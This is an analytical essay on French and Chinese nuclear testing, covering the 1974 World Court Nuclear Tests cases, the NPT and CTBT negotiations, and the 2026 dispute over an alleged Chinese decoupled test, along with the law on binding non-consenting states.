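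French officials made the promise firmer over the next four months, as the judges recorded in the International Court of Justice's *Nuclear Tests Case (Australia v. France)* (1974):

| Date in 1974 | Statement |
|---|---|
| 8 June | The president's office says France "will be in a position" to test underground after the summer |
| 10 June | The French embassy tells New Zealand that the coming tests will be the last in the atmosphere "in the normal course of events" |
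| 25 July | Giscard says at a press conference that he had made clear this round of atmospheric tests would be the last |
| 16 August | The defence minister says on television that the government has done its best to make these the last atmospheric tests |
| 25 September | The foreign minister tells the United Nations that France has taken steps to test underground "as early as next year" |
| 11 October | The defence minister says twice that there will be no atmospheric tests in 1975, and agrees that he has not added "in the normal course of events" |

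Giscard also wrote to Kirk on 1 July. Kirk was satisfied and told reporters it was now "as certain as anybody could be" that these were the last atmospheric tests, according to the Press's *Firmer test assurance* (1974). Australia's attorney-general, Lionel Murphy, was not satisfied. He told the Senate on 26 September that France had said it could test underground but had not promised to stop testing in the air. He said Australia had nothing to protect it "in legal terms".

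Murphy had reason to be cautious, because in early October the French government was still unwilling to give an unequivocal assurance. It was also not considering joining the 1963 treaty, which it still regarded as a misleading way to pursue disarmament. Even the statement of 11 October covered only the following year.

### How the Court turned the statements into an obligation

On 20 December 1974 the Court ruled, by nine votes to six in each case, that France had bound itself to stop and that there was nothing left to decide. It did not rule on whether it had jurisdiction or whether the tests were lawful.

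The judges first asked what Australia and New Zealand wanted. They concluded from the two countries' applications, diplomatic notes and public statements that the aim had always been to end the tests. They then asked whether France had met that aim.

To answer the second question, the majority set out a doctrine of unilateral declarations, which are promises that one state makes without a treaty. Under this doctrine, a public statement, spoken or written, creates a legal obligation if the state that makes it intends to be bound. The promise is binding even if no other state accepts it, offers something in return or replies. Judges determine the intention by interpreting the statement, and should read it narrowly if it limits the state's freedom of action. The obligation rests on good faith, as the duty to keep a treaty does, so other states may rely on the promise and demand that the state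 keep it.

The majority then applied these rules to France. The judges treated a president's public statements about foreign relations as acts of the state, and they read all the French statements together. They gave particular weight to Giscard's remarks of 25 July and the defence minister's of 11 October, because both dropped the qualification "in the normal course of events". They held that France must have expected other governments to rely on what it said. They concluded that it had therefore promised the whole world to hold no more atmospheric tests in the South Pacific, and could not change its mind whenever it liked.

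The general doctrine is sensible, because governments constantly rely on one another's public promises when making decisions. But the French statements read more like the announcement of a plan than a promise, and France had always denied any legal duty to stop, so they were a poor example of the doctrine. If the judges had really read the statements narrowly, they would probably have agreed with Murphy.

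*Word Made Law* (Franck, 1975) welcomed the doctrine but noted how far it went beyond earlier cases. In 1933 the Court's predecessor had held Norway to a remark by its foreign minister about Greenland, but Denmark had made a promise in return and then acted on Norway's. Australia and New Zealand made no such promise and did not act on the French statements. They continued their lawsuit and argued that the statements were inconclusive, so, as Franck observed, only the Court had relied on them.

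Franck proposed that judges ask whether other states with an interest in the matter could reasonably take a government's words as a commitment, rather than search for the government's real intention. This test is easier to apply, but it would not clearly have favoured the majority, since Murphy had publicly explained why he did not take France's words as a commitment.

Franck also thought the judges wanted to avoid a confrontation. If they had declared the tests illegal, France might have ignored them, as it had ignored the order of 1973. The judges might equally have found the tests legal, for example because the 1963 treaty did not bind states outside it, or because Australia could not prove any injury. But France was less likely to defy the court by December 1974, because it had already stopped atmospheric tests and could have obeyed a ruling against them without giving anything up. A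 ruling that the tests were legal was the greater danger for Australia and New Zealand, and would have helped China, which was still testing in the air.

### The dissenters' objection

Four of the six dissenting judges, Onyeama, Dillard and colleagues (1974), argued in their *Joint Dissenting Opinion* that the majority had rewritten the case. New Zealand had asked the Court to declare that French tests that caused fallout violated its rights, and that further tests would too. Such a declaration would have covered the tests since 1966, including those of 1973 and 1974, and a promise about future tests could not settle whether those had been lawful.

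The dissenters gave two reasons why a ruling on France's past tests would still have been useful. First, New Zealand had since 1966 reserved the right to claim compensation, and its lawyers had told the judges that a claim might follow. Second, a declaration that a state has broken the law can itself be a remedy, as the Court had held in 1949 in a case between Britain and Albania. The dissenters also complained that the majority had never asked Australia or New Zealand what would satisfy them. If the majority was wrong, New Zealand could not simply sue again, because France had withdrawn from the agreements that gave the Court jurisdiction.

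The objection is stronger for New Zealand than for Australia. According to the summary in the International Court of Justice's *Nuclear Tests Case (New Zealand v. France)*, Australia had asked the judges to declare "further" tests unlawful and to order France not to conduct them. Its lawyers had also said repeatedly that they would welcome a French promise, so the majority could fairly conclude that Australia mainly wanted the tests to stop. New Zealand had asked only for a ruling on the law, which the Court did not give.

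The judgment nevertheless gave Australia and New Zealand more than Murphy thought they had in September, because France could no longer claim that they had misunderstood its promise to end atmospheric tests. *Promise on tests* (Press, 1976) reports that Giscard repeated the promise to New Zealand's prime minister, Robert Muldoon, in April 1976, but would not say when underground tests would end.

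### Protest against the underground tests

France carried out 147 underground tests in Polynesia between 1975 and 1996, according to its Atomic Energy Commission (CEA, 2026). These tests damaged the atolls. At a 2025 hearing of an Assemblée nationale inquiry, one speaker described large cracks and several tsunamis, and named tests from 1977, 1978 and 1979 among the causes.

François Mitterrand's new government halted the tests in 1981, less than a week after he took office. *Mururoa suspended*, a newspaper report from that June, quotes defence officials saying the decision was not final. Testing soon resumed. In 1995, the British journalist Dejevsky quoted a French defence minister's count of 86 tests under Mitterrand.

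On 10 July 1985 French secret agents sank the Greenpeace ship *Rainbow Warrior* in Auckland harbour, where it was preparing to sail to Mururoa, and a photographer, Fernando Pereira, drowned. France at first denied responsibility. Charles Hernu, the defence minister who had called off the 1981 tests, lost his job over the attack. New Zealand police caught two of the agents, who pleaded guilty to manslaughter. After mediation by the UN secretary-general, France apologised and paid New Zealand seven million dollars.

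That August, members of the South Pacific Forum, a regional group of governments, signed the Treaty of Rarotonga, which created a nuclear-free zone. They promised not to make, possess or test nuclear weapons, or to let others station or test them on their territory. They could not bind France, so they wrote protocols for the nuclear powers to sign. France signed only in March 1996, after its last test.

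### New Zealand's return to the Court in 1995

In June 1995 the new French president, Jacques Chirac, announced a final series of eight underground tests, ending a three-year moratorium. New Zealand wanted to bring France back before the Court, but France no longer accepted the Court's general jurisdiction. New Zealand therefore relied on a sentence in the 1974 judgment that allowed it to request an examination "if the basis of this Judgment were to be affected". The majority had added that France's withdrawal from the General Act would not by itself prevent such a request.

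New Zealand filed the request on 21 August, arguing that its original complaint had covered radioactive contamination from any type of French test. The law report *Request for an Examination of the Situation* (2021) explains that the judges in 1974 had accepted the move underground as a solution because they assumed it would be safe. New Zealand argued that if underground tests could contaminate the sea, that assumption was wrong and the case should reopen. Australia, Samoa, Solomon Islands, the Marshall Islands and Micronesia asked to join the case. France exploded the first device on 5 September, before the judges had ruled.

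The International Court of Justice dismissed New Zealand's request on 22 September 1995, by twelve votes to three. According to the Court's *Summary of the Order of 22 September 1995* (1995), the request did not fall within the terms of the sentence in the 1974 judgment on which New Zealand relied. That judgment rested on a French promise about atmospheric tests, so only a return to atmospheric testing could affect its basis, and France was testing underground.

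This was a reasonable reading of the judgment. New Zealand had conceded in its request that the judges included the sentence in case France broke its word about atmospheric tests. But New Zealand's 1973 application had covered any French nuclear test in the region that caused fallout, and did not mention the atmosphere. The majority narrowed the claim in 1974 when they decided what New Zealand really wanted, and New Zealand lost in 1995 largely because of that decision. The 1974 dissenters had been right that it would be hard for New Zealand to return to the Court.

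### Why France stopped in 1974

The World Court's judgment and the fallout that reached Tahiti from the Centaure test of 17 July 1974 both came too late to have caused the halt. Giscard's office had announced the move to underground testing almost six weeks before the test.

French engineers were preparing for underground tests before Giscard became president. *France to continue tests; N.Z. in total dispute*, a newspaper report from January 1974, records that France began drilling in 1973 at Fangataufa, the smaller of the two test atolls, and that officials were known to be considering underground tests, although Pompidou did not mention them when he spoke about the programme. The first underground test there followed in June 1975. Giscard therefore did not start the move underground, but he announced it very quickly and may have ended atmospheric testing sooner than Pompidou would have.

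The drilling may have been partly a response to protest, since it began in the same year as the lawsuit and the frigates, and a year after McTaggart's first voyage. Publicly, though, the government told parliament on 2 May 1973 that it did not plan to cancel or change the test programme, whatever Australia and other countries said.

The government gave a technical explanation, citing the "stage reached" in its nuclear programme in June 1974 and the stage reached in its technology in September. The weapons designers' published history, CEA's *La Direction des Applications Militaires au cœur de la dissuasion nucléaire française* (2025), supports this. It describes the underground tests as particularly productive because they gave good measurements and freed the crews from waiting for the right weather. Its account of the move underground does not mention protest or the Court. The designers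 had an interest in presenting the move as their own choice, so the omission is only weak evidence that protest did not matter.

The 1973 tests proved a new kind of trigger for hydrogen bombs, which later made it possible to build lighter warheads. In April 1974 the government decided to build the M4, a submarine missile that would carry several of them. France therefore still had much testing to do when it stopped testing in the atmosphere. But it had tested its hydrogen bomb in 1968, and the remaining work was mostly on making warheads smaller. Its last 15 atmospheric tests had an average yield of about 40 kilotons, and it had already contained a 127-kiloton test inside a mountain in Algeria. By 1972 the size of its explosions no longer required testing in the atmosphere, but France needed shafts under the atolls that would contain them.

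In 1963 the French government argued that the other powers could give up atmospheric tests because they had already done so many. By 1974 France had also done enough to give them up, and it would probably have moved much of its testing underground within a few years even if nobody had protested.

France's technical readiness to test underground does not fully explain why it stopped testing in the air. China held its first underground test in 1969 and kept testing in the air for another eleven years. France had tested underground in Algeria until 1966, then returned to atmospheric tests in Polynesia. A government that can test underground may still want to use both methods, especially if atmospheric tests are cheaper and the site is already built. Giscard gave up atmospheric tests entirely and said so in public. His diplomats sent the announcement to Canberra and Wellington within days, less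 than a month before the hearings in The Hague. The protests and the lawsuit are the most likely reason France stopped completely and made promises about it.

The World Court case and Pacific protest were less important in ending French atmospheric tests than the new shafts for underground testing. In 1973, France continued atmospheric testing despite a court order in favour of Australia and New Zealand, their frigates at sea and boycotts in their ports, because it was not yet ready to test underground. After 1975, protesters asked France to stop underground tests as well, which would have meant giving up nuclear explosions altogether, and France continued testing until 1991.

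## How France and China came to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty and sign the comprehensive ban

France and China have never joined the 1963 treaty, but both acceded to the NPT in 1992 and signed the CTBT on 24 September 1996, the day it opened for signature. The NPT placed few limits on them, because it recognised both as nuclear-weapon states and let them go on testing. The CTBT was more restrictive because it bans all nuclear tests, including those underground, and both governments carried out a last series of tests before they signed.

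| | France | China |
|---|---|---|
| Last atmospheric test | September 1974 | October 1980 |
| Public promise to hold no more | 1974 | March 1986 |
| Accession to the NPT | August 1992 | March 1992 |
| Last acknowledged test | 27 January 1996 | 29 July 1996 |
| Signature of the CTBT | 24 September 1996 | 24 September 1996 |
| Ratification of the CTBT | April 1998 | Not ratified |

### Twenty-four years outside the NPT

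The NPT opened for signature on 1 July 1968. It defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, which France and China had both done. They could have joined, kept their bombs, built more and continued to test. In return they would have had to promise not to help other countries get nuclear weapons, and to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

France and China both refused to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) at first. France abstained when the UN General Assembly endorsed the text in June 1968. It objected, as de Gaulle had to the test ban in 1963, that the treaty restricted countries without nuclear weapons and left the big arsenals alone. Its delegate said that France would not sign but would behave in this field exactly as the states that did. France thus accepted the treaty's main duty without approving the bargain behind it. The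 Chinese government, which did not yet hold China's seat at the United Nations, made no such promise and called the NPT a Soviet-American plot to preserve a nuclear monopoly.

The refusals mattered mostly for nuclear exports, because each government decided for itself what counted as helping another country get the bomb. In the 1970s France agreed to sell Pakistan a plant for separating plutonium, then backed out under American pressure. It also built Iraq a research reactor, which Israel bombed in 1981. Both deals provided for international inspections, so France was roughly keeping its word, though it was not being cautious. China seems to have gone much further. Western analysts widely believe that it gave Pakistan a bomb design and enriched uranium in the early 1980s, which the NPT would have forbidden.

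### How China stopped testing in the air

China exploded its last atmospheric device on 16 October 1980, but did not announce that it was the last. Its next test, two years later, was underground, as were the 17 that followed. On 21 March 1986 the premier, Zhao Ziyang, told a meeting in Beijing for the UN's International Year of Peace that China had not tested in the atmosphere for many years and would not do so again.

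Giscard made his promise during France's last atmospheric test series. The Chinese government waited more than five years after its own last atmospheric test, until it knew it could manage without them. Zhao's pledge probably binds China in law under the World Court's reasoning in the French case, since he made it in public and without conditions. No court has ruled on the question, and China did not accept the Court's jurisdiction, so nobody could have sued it as Australia and New Zealand sued France.

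China had strong technical reasons to stop testing in the atmosphere. By 1980 it had tested its largest warheads, which were the hardest to test underground, and it did not need to test its smaller weapons in the open air. Chinese officials had also told the Americans that they could move testing underground faster with American technology, which suggests that they already intended to move but lacked the skill to do it quickly.

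Diplomacy probably explains China's promise to give up atmospheric tests better than it explains why China had stopped them. China had opened relations with the United States in 1979 and wanted foreign trade and technology. It had also joined the disarmament conference in Geneva in 1980 and the International Atomic Energy Agency in 1984. By 1986 China lost almost nothing by making the promise, which also removed an old complaint against it.

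### Joining in 1992

François Mitterrand announced in June 1991 that France would join the NPT. Two months later, during a visit by Japan's prime minister, China's premier, Li Peng, announced that China would join too. China acceded in March 1992 and France in August.

The end of the Cold War had weakened French and Chinese objections to the treaty. De Gaulle had complained that the two leading powers made agreements that left their own arsenals untouched, and China had said for years that those powers should cut their forces first. In July 1991 the United States and the Soviet Union signed START I, which required large cuts in their long-range weapons. The Soviet Union broke up that December, which made it harder to describe the NPT as a way for two superpowers to run the world.

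France and China also had more reason to want the treaty to work. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors uncovered a secret nuclear weapons programme in Iraq, an NPT member, and the break-up of the Soviet Union left nuclear weapons in several new countries. The NPT's first term was due to end in 1995, when its parties would decide whether to extend it. France and China had an interest in voting because the treaty protected their special rank as nuclear-weapon states.

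China also wanted to improve its standing after its army killed protesters in Beijing in June 1989 and Western governments imposed sanctions. Joining the NPT was an easy way to do so. Mitterrand's announcement also meant that China would soon be the only recognised nuclear power outside the treaty. China announced its own decision two months after France, which suggests, but does not prove, that the prospect of being alone influenced it.

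### France stops, then starts again

In April 1992 France's new prime minister, Pierre Bérégovoy, told the National Assembly that France would suspend its tests for the rest of the year. The Soviet Union had declared a moratorium the previous October, and Congress imposed one on the US programme in autumn 1992. Britain tested in Nevada, so it had to stop too. By the end of 1992 China was the only one of the five recognised nuclear powers still testing.

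Mitterrand kept extending the French moratorium and predicted in 1994 that no successor would dare to end it. Jacques Chirac ended it within a month of taking office, announcing on 13 June 1995 that France would conduct eight tests, beginning in September and finishing by May 1996, and would then sign a complete ban.

The weapons designers wanted three things from the series. They had to finish checking a new submarine warhead, the TN 75. They wanted to prove a "robust" design, one that would still work if its materials aged or a factory made its parts slightly differently, so they could base later warheads on it. They also wanted measurements to check the computer models that would replace testing.

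The first explosion, on 5 September 1995, set off riots in Tahiti, where protesters burned part of the international airport and looted shops in Papeete. The French navy seized Greenpeace vessels near the test site. Australia and New Zealand recalled their ambassadors, and shoppers in several countries boycotted French wine. New Zealand tried to reopen its case at the World Court but failed. In December the UN General Assembly voted to deplore continued testing, without naming France or China.

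Chirac declared the series over on 29 January 1996, after six tests rather than the planned eight. The protests may have led him to cancel the last two, but he had said from the start that the purpose was to collect enough data, and the designers may already have had it. He then closed the Pacific test site, which gave a stronger assurance than a statement because France would need years to build another.

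### How simulation replaced testing

France's Atomic Energy Commission describes simulation as a way of guaranteeing a warhead by calculation, with experiments to check each part of the calculation. The method works roughly as follows:

1. Physicists write equations for each stage of an explosion, from the chemical explosive to the fusion of the second stage, and programmers turn them into code for very large computers.
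2. Experimenters test the stages separately. They take X-ray pictures of a mock core as it implodes, with material that cannot start a nuclear explosion. They also fire a very large laser, the Mégajoule near Bordeaux, at tiny targets to reproduce the heat and pressure of the later stages.
3. The designers run the complete code on weapons that France has already exploded and compare the results with the old measurements.
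4. They build new warheads only close to the robust design tested in 1995–96, where they have most reason to trust the code.

The third and fourth steps explain why the designers pressed for a last series, since simulation depends on good records of real explosions. France has since put two new warheads into service without testing either at full yield, one for its aircraft in 2009 and one for its submarines several years later. The designers have an interest in calling the method reliable, but French governments have relied on it for the whole deterrent.

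France had more test data to draw on than China. It had carried out 210 tests, including safety trials, while China is known to have carried out 45. The United States had carried out more than 1,000. A ban on all tests would therefore preserve a wide gap in knowledge. France and China had made much the same complaint about the partial ban in 1963, but both signed the comprehensive one.

### China's last tests

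China ignored the halt that the other powers had begun and tested nine times between May 1992 and July 1996. One of these tests took place on 15 May 1995, four days after the NPT's parties extended the treaty indefinitely and asked the nuclear powers to show "utmost restraint" over testing. Japan, the only country to have suffered a nuclear attack, froze part of its aid to China that summer.

The Chinese government defended the tests in a statement of 8 June 1996, which its UN mission circulated that month (Wang 1996, *Letter dated 8 June 1996 from the Chargé d’affaires a.i.*). It said it had "always exercised utmost restraint", borrowing the phrase from the NPT conference. It announced one more test before September, "to ensure the safety of its nuclear weapons", and a moratorium after that. It also noted that China had called in October 1993 for a complete ban no later than 1996. China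 had made that call on the day of an underground test. The 1996 deadline gave its designers about three years to finish their work, and foreign analysts generally think they spent that time on smaller warheads for a new generation of missiles.

China held its final test on 29 July 1996 and began its moratorium the next day. In *Letter dated 29 July 1996 from the Permanent Representative of China* (Qin, 1996), the government said it had stopped testing because China had built "a capable and effective nuclear self-defence force" and was answering the appeal of the many states without nuclear weapons.

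In the same statement, China said that all nuclear powers should promise never to use nuclear weapons first, bring home any they kept abroad and respect nuclear-free zones, and that all states should negotiate the weapons' abolition. Much of this came from the plan that Zhou Enlai had sent to heads of government in August 1963 as an alternative to the test ban. In 1996 China stopped testing without waiting for other states to meet its demands.

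### The bargaining in Geneva

In late 1993, the UN General Assembly asked the Conference on Disarmament, a standing body in Geneva, to negotiate a complete ban, and talks began in January 1994. France and China, which had not taken part in the 1963 talks, joined these from the beginning. The conference had 38 members at first and decided by consensus, so the two countries had as much power to block the text as the United States or Russia. According to *30 years later* (Hall, 2026), French and Chinese announcements of final tests strained the talks.

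France and Britain at first wanted to keep the right to test occasionally for safety, but gave this up in April 1995. The nuclear powers still had to decide whether to allow very small explosions. On 10 August 1995, two months after Chirac had announced his tests and with protests growing, France backed a ban on all nuclear explosions, however small, known as the zero-yield standard. Bill Clinton did the same for the United States the next day. France could accept this standard because its last test series was about to supply the data it needed, and it badly wanted something to offer its critics. The protests therefore probably did more to strengthen the treaty than to shorten the test series.

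China wanted the comprehensive ban to allow peaceful nuclear explosions, arguing that a developing country should not give up a technology that might be useful for mining or large engineering works. Almost every other government objected, since nobody can tell a peaceful device from a weapon by its explosion. China yielded on 6 June 1996, two days before its second-to-last test. In return, the treaty lets any party ask a conference, held every ten years, to consider allowing such explosions. This concession is nearly worthless, because the conference would have to agree unanimously, the treaty would then have to be amended, and the conference cannot meet until the treaty is in force.

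Under the comprehensive test ban, a party that suspects a secret test can ask for inspectors to visit the site. The United States wanted inspections to be easy to obtain, and wanted states to be able to support a request with data from their own satellites and sensors. China feared that the Americans would use inspections to spy, as the Soviet Union had feared in 1963. It wanted requests to be based on data from the treaty's own monitoring stations and to need approval by two-thirds of the 51-member executive council, or 34 votes. The two countries settled on 30 votes, four more than a simple majority, and China accepted data from national sensors as long as states did not obtain it by espionage.

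China also wanted the treaty to include a promise by the nuclear powers not to use their weapons first, but dropped the demand when it found too little support.

### The rule of 44

The negotiators then had to decide which states must ratify before the treaty could take effect. The 1963 treaty had needed only three ratifications. Britain, Russia and China insisted on a much stricter rule because none of them wanted to be bound while India, Pakistan and Israel, which had nuclear weapons or could soon build them, remained free to test. The treaty therefore names 44 states that had nuclear reactors and took part in the final talks, and it cannot take effect until all of them have ratified.

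India was on the list and announced in June 1996 that it would not sign. Its diplomats argued that the treaty did not commit the nuclear powers to disarm and let them keep improving their weapons in laboratories while other countries had no way to catch up. France and China, now among the powers India was criticizing, had made the same argument about underground tests when they opposed the 1963 treaty.

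India blocked agreement in Geneva that August, so Australia took the text to the General Assembly, which adopted it on 10 September by 158 votes to 3, with 5 abstentions. India, Bhutan and Libya voted against it, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *China's Signature on Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, which also gives the vote count. Clinton signed first, with the pen Kennedy had used for the 1963 treaty, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. The Chinese ministry says China signed directly after the United States, the host country.

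France and Britain ratified the comprehensive ban on the same day in April 1998, the first nuclear powers to do so. China has still not ratified it. Chinese officials say they support the treaty and are preparing to carry it out, but most observers think they are waiting for the United States, whose Senate rejected it in 1999.

### Why they changed their minds

The simplest explanation, though an incomplete one, is that both countries had finished developing their weapons. A test ban in 1963 would have stopped France and China before they had hydrogen bombs. By 1996 both had had them for almost thirty years and had just completed work on smaller warheads, and both governments said more or less openly that they were stopping because they had what they needed. This explains well why each signed in September 1996 and not in 1993. But weapons designers can always think of another useful test,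 and China's had carried out far fewer than anyone else's except Britain's, so something else also had to persuade the two governments to stop.

Recognition as nuclear powers explains why France and China could accept the NPT but not the 1963 treaty. The earlier treaty gave three governments a veto over amendments and would have made France and China ordinary members. The NPT gave all five the same status and closed the list of recognised nuclear powers to everyone else. But this status had been available since 1968, so it does not explain why France and China waited until 1992 to join.

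The end of the Cold War better explains when France and China joined the NPT. It also led Moscow and Washington to stop testing, which left France and China without their best excuse for testing. But it cannot fully explain why they signed the CTBT, because both countries kept testing for years after the Cold War ended, China without a break.

Reputation is the hardest motive to measure, and Alastair Iain Johnston, the Harvard political scientist who has studied it most closely in China's case, changed his emphasis over time. His January 1996 article *Learning Versus Adaptation* distinguished two kinds of change. A government adapts when it changes its tactics to suit new conditions but keeps the same goals and view of the world. It learns when it changes its mind about what makes it secure, for example by coming to believe that limits on everyone's weapons, including its own, can protect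 it better than more weapons would. Because the two can look alike from outside, Johnston looked at whether China had joined agreements that would reduce its relative power. He found mostly adaptation. China had joined agreements that required little of it and avoided those that restricted it, though a growing community of Chinese arms control specialists was beginning to think differently.

The CTBT, which China signed eight months later, was harder to explain because it restricted China's weapons programme more than the American one. In his book *Social States* (2008), Johnston argued that neither material interest nor a change of beliefs fully explained the signature. He also pointed to what he called social influence: Chinese leaders cared how other states, especially developing countries, regarded them, and did not want to be seen wrecking a treaty that nearly everyone supported. The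 statement of 29 July 1996 fits his account, since it gave the appeal of non-nuclear states as its first reason. Governments like to give flattering reasons for what they do, and China had ignored the same appeal for the previous four years, but a treaty with a deadline made it harder to ignore.

China's signature can also be read less generously. By September 1996 India had refused to sign, so China knew that the treaty might not take effect for a long time, if ever. Until it did, China could get credit for signing without having to accept inspections. But it did give up its known test programme, which was a real sacrifice for a country that had run so few tests. Most likely, France and China both refused to stop testing until they had weapons they could rely on, and then stopped at that point because a nearly universal treaty was about to make further testing very embarrassing. In Johnston's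 terms, this is closer to adaptation than learning, at least for the leaders who made the decision.

### A treaty in limbo

Thirty years later the CTBT is still not in force. It has 188 signatories but lacks ratification from nine of the 44 named states. India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States have signed without ratifying, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. Since 1996 only India, Pakistan and North Korea have openly tested, and none has done so since 2017.

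The moratorium came under strain in October 2025, when President Donald Trump said that the United States would resume testing "on an equal basis" with other countries. On 6 February 2026, American under-secretary of state Thomas DiNanno told the Conference on Disarmament that China had carried out a secret nuclear test on 22 June 2020 and had prepared for tests with yields of hundreds of tons. According to *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026), this was the first time Washington had directly accused China of violating its obligations as a signatory. The United States had raised only "concerns" in a 2019 report.

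DiNanno said that China had hidden the explosion by decoupling, or setting off the device in a large underground cavity. The air in the cavity absorbs much of the shock, so distant seismometers record a weaker signal. Liang cites a 2012 study by the US National Academies, which found that a cavity in salt had once reduced the apparent yield 70-fold, but that a cavity in hard rock would reduce it only 20- to 40-fold. China tested in granite and other rock at Lop Nur, where a 400-ton explosion might therefore register as only 10 to 20 tons.

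The public evidence does not settle the matter. Floyd (2026), who heads the organisation that runs the treaty's monitoring network, said the network had recorded two very small seismic events 12 seconds apart at the time in question. Its estimated locations for them are about 60 kilometres apart. The network can reliably identify nuclear explosions of about 500 tons or more, and these events were far below that, so its data alone could not establish their cause. NORSAR, a Norwegian seismological institute, found a signal that could have come from an explosion or an earthquake, and said it could neither confirm nor refute the charge. *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China* (2026), from the Polish research institute PISM, noted in February that no other government had confirmed the charge.

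China's foreign ministry called the accusation "completely groundless" and a pretext for American tests. Its ambassador in Vienna, Li Song, argued in the ministry's *China’s Permanent Representative to the UN and Other International Organizations in Vienna* (2026) that the charge must be false because the network had found nothing consistent with a nuclear test. That does not follow, since the network cannot identify explosions as small as the alleged one. But the American government has not published evidence that would let outsiders check its claim.

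If the charge is true, China's gain depends on the size of the explosion. The National Academies study found that tests below 100 tons are useful mainly for safety and for simple fission devices, while tests between 100 tons and one kiloton can help improve implosion designs and prove compact weapons. China, with only 45 past tests, would have more use for such data than the United States would. Secrecy would also fit Johnston's account, since a government that hides a test still cares about its reputation.

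The treaty allows inspections to settle disputes like this one, but only once it is in force. Had it been in force, inspectors could have visited Lop Nur soon after the tremors if 30 members of the council had agreed. By not ratifying the treaty, the United States has helped to block the inspections that would be the best way to prove its case or clear China.

The United States has meanwhile tried to improve its detection. On 30 September 2026 the National Nuclear Security Administration, which runs the American weapons laboratories, set off chemical explosives in a tunnel in Nevada. According to NNSA (2026), the experiment was designed to help detect decoupled explosions, the kind the United States accuses China of conducting. Researchers recorded ground movement, low-frequency sound and electromagnetic signals, and released radioactive tracers to see how gas would escape. The results may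 help identify a future test, but they are less likely to settle what happened in 2020, because better models cannot restore signals that the instruments did not record.

### Talks about visits

According to the Arms Control Association, American officials said the two governments had also held quiet, mid-level discussions of testing and China's forces alongside meetings of the five recognised nuclear powers. The Russian radio station Govorit Moskva, summarising a September 2026 Wall Street Journal report, listed the venues as Geneva, New York and Casablanca. It said the talks were about reducing risks and finding new verification methods, and were not meant to produce an arms control agreement.

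In October CNN reported that the United States and China were discussing visits to each other's nuclear sites. *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (Atwood and Winkie 2026) describes the Trump administration as pushing for the idea, but CNA's *US and China discuss reciprocal visits to nuclear sites* (2026), citing the same CNN report, says that China raised it first. The two countries had discussed visits to American national laboratories and their Chinese equivalents. *媒体：中美初步讨论互访核设施* (2026), a summary by the Russian state outlet Sputnik, says that the Americans were also willing to include test sites.

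In 2005, the Arms Control Association and other groups proposed confidence-building measures at test sites, but some governments dismissed them as premature, according to the association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026). In 2023 Jill Hruby, then head of the American nuclear security agency, suggested that the United States, Russia and China use radiation detectors to monitor one another's subcritical experiments. These experiments use fissile material but stop short of a self-sustaining chain reaction, so the treaty allows them. Detectors at the site could confirm that an experiment had stayed below that limit, which distant seismometers cannot do.

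Visits to laboratories would build some trust but could not show what had happened under Lop Nur. Visits to test sites would be more useful, especially if the hosts let the visitors bring instruments. China has shown interest in the idea, although in 1996 it bargained hard to make inspections difficult. Visits by invitation are easier for China to accept because it chooses what to show and can stop them at any time.

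China still refuses to discuss limits on the size of its arsenal. In February its disarmament ambassador, Shen Jian, called three-way talks with the United States and Russia "unfair, unreasonable and unfeasible" because China has far fewer weapons than the United States, the Star Tribune reported. An American official, Christopher Yeaw, said in Geneva the same month that China might reach parity within four or five years, according to Newsday. If he is right, China will soon be unable to argue, as it has since 1963, that the countries with the most weapons should disarm first.

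## When restraint by two powers survives a third that is not bound

The 1963 treaty lasted through seventeen years of French and Chinese atmospheric tests. Later agreements between Washington and Moscow have been less durable, and American leaders gave China's weapons as a reason for leaving one in 2019 and for letting another lapse in 2026. Whether restraint lasts depends more on whether the leading powers could do better against the third by dropping it than on international law, which gives two powers almost no means of binding a third. In 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union could not do better that way, because France and China were far behind and the treaty still allowed underground testing.

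### Binding a state that has not agreed

Under article 34 of the 1969 *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, a treaty creates neither duties nor rights for a third state without its consent. Article 35 allows a duty only if the parties intend one and the third state expressly accepts it in writing. Rights are easier to acquire, since the third state is presumed to agree to them under article 36. Under article 37, changing or cancelling a duty that a third state has accepted generally requires the consent of both that state and the parties.

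The convention came after the 1963 treaty. France cast the only vote against the convention, for unrelated reasons, and has never joined it. But the rule that a treaty binds only the states that consent to it is much older, and lawyers regard that rule as binding on every state. France and China therefore did not break the 1963 treaty by testing in the air.

Under Article 38, a treaty rule can bind a state that has not consented to it if the rule also becomes custom, the unwritten law that grows out of what states do. To decide whether a rule is custom, lawyers look for a widespread, general practice among states and for *opinio juris*, the belief that law requires the practice, according to Gautam in *Testing Customs*. The UN's International Law Commission says in its *Draft conclusions on identification of customary international law, with commentaries* that customary rules bind all states,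 with a few exceptions.

A customary ban on atmospheric testing probably did not exist when Australia and New Zealand sued France, and the World Court never ruled on the question. By the early 1970s more than a hundred states had promised not to test in the atmosphere, which was some evidence of a general rule, but most of them could not have tested anyway. The Court had said in 1969 that the practice behind a customary rule should include the states whose interests the rule specially affects, and two of the five nuclear powers were still testing in the air. A state that holds back because a treaty requires it does not show that it would feel bound without the treaty. The original parties had also kept a right to withdraw, which is hard to reconcile with a duty that every state owes to all others.

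Even if the test ban had become customary law, France and China would have had a defence. A state that objects openly while a customary rule is forming, and keeps objecting, is a "persistent objector", and the rule does not bind it. Both governments had denounced the ban from the start and tested in defiance of it. An objection first made after the rule has formed does not work. On the conventional view, a state can never withdraw from a customary rule once it is bound. Bradley and Gulati question this view in *Withdrawing from International Custom* and find it odd that leaving a treaty should be easier than leaving custom. Under the conventional view, the United States could leave the test ban treaty on three months' notice and still be bound by the customary version.

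Under the law on custom, a government that objects early and openly to a rule is therefore protected from it, but only for as long as it keeps objecting. France stopped defending atmospheric tests in 1974, and China had stopped by 1986. *Nuclear Weapons*, a Cambridge textbook, holds that customary rules restrain testing today. If so, those rules began to bind France and China only after both had stopped testing in the atmosphere.

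The UN Security Council has more power over outsiders than a treaty does, because every member of the United Nations has agreed in advance to carry out its decisions. In October 2006 it ordered North Korea to stop testing, but North Korea tested five more times. The Council could not have given France such an order, since France has a veto, and the Beijing government did not take China's seat until 1971.

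### The smallest group that gains

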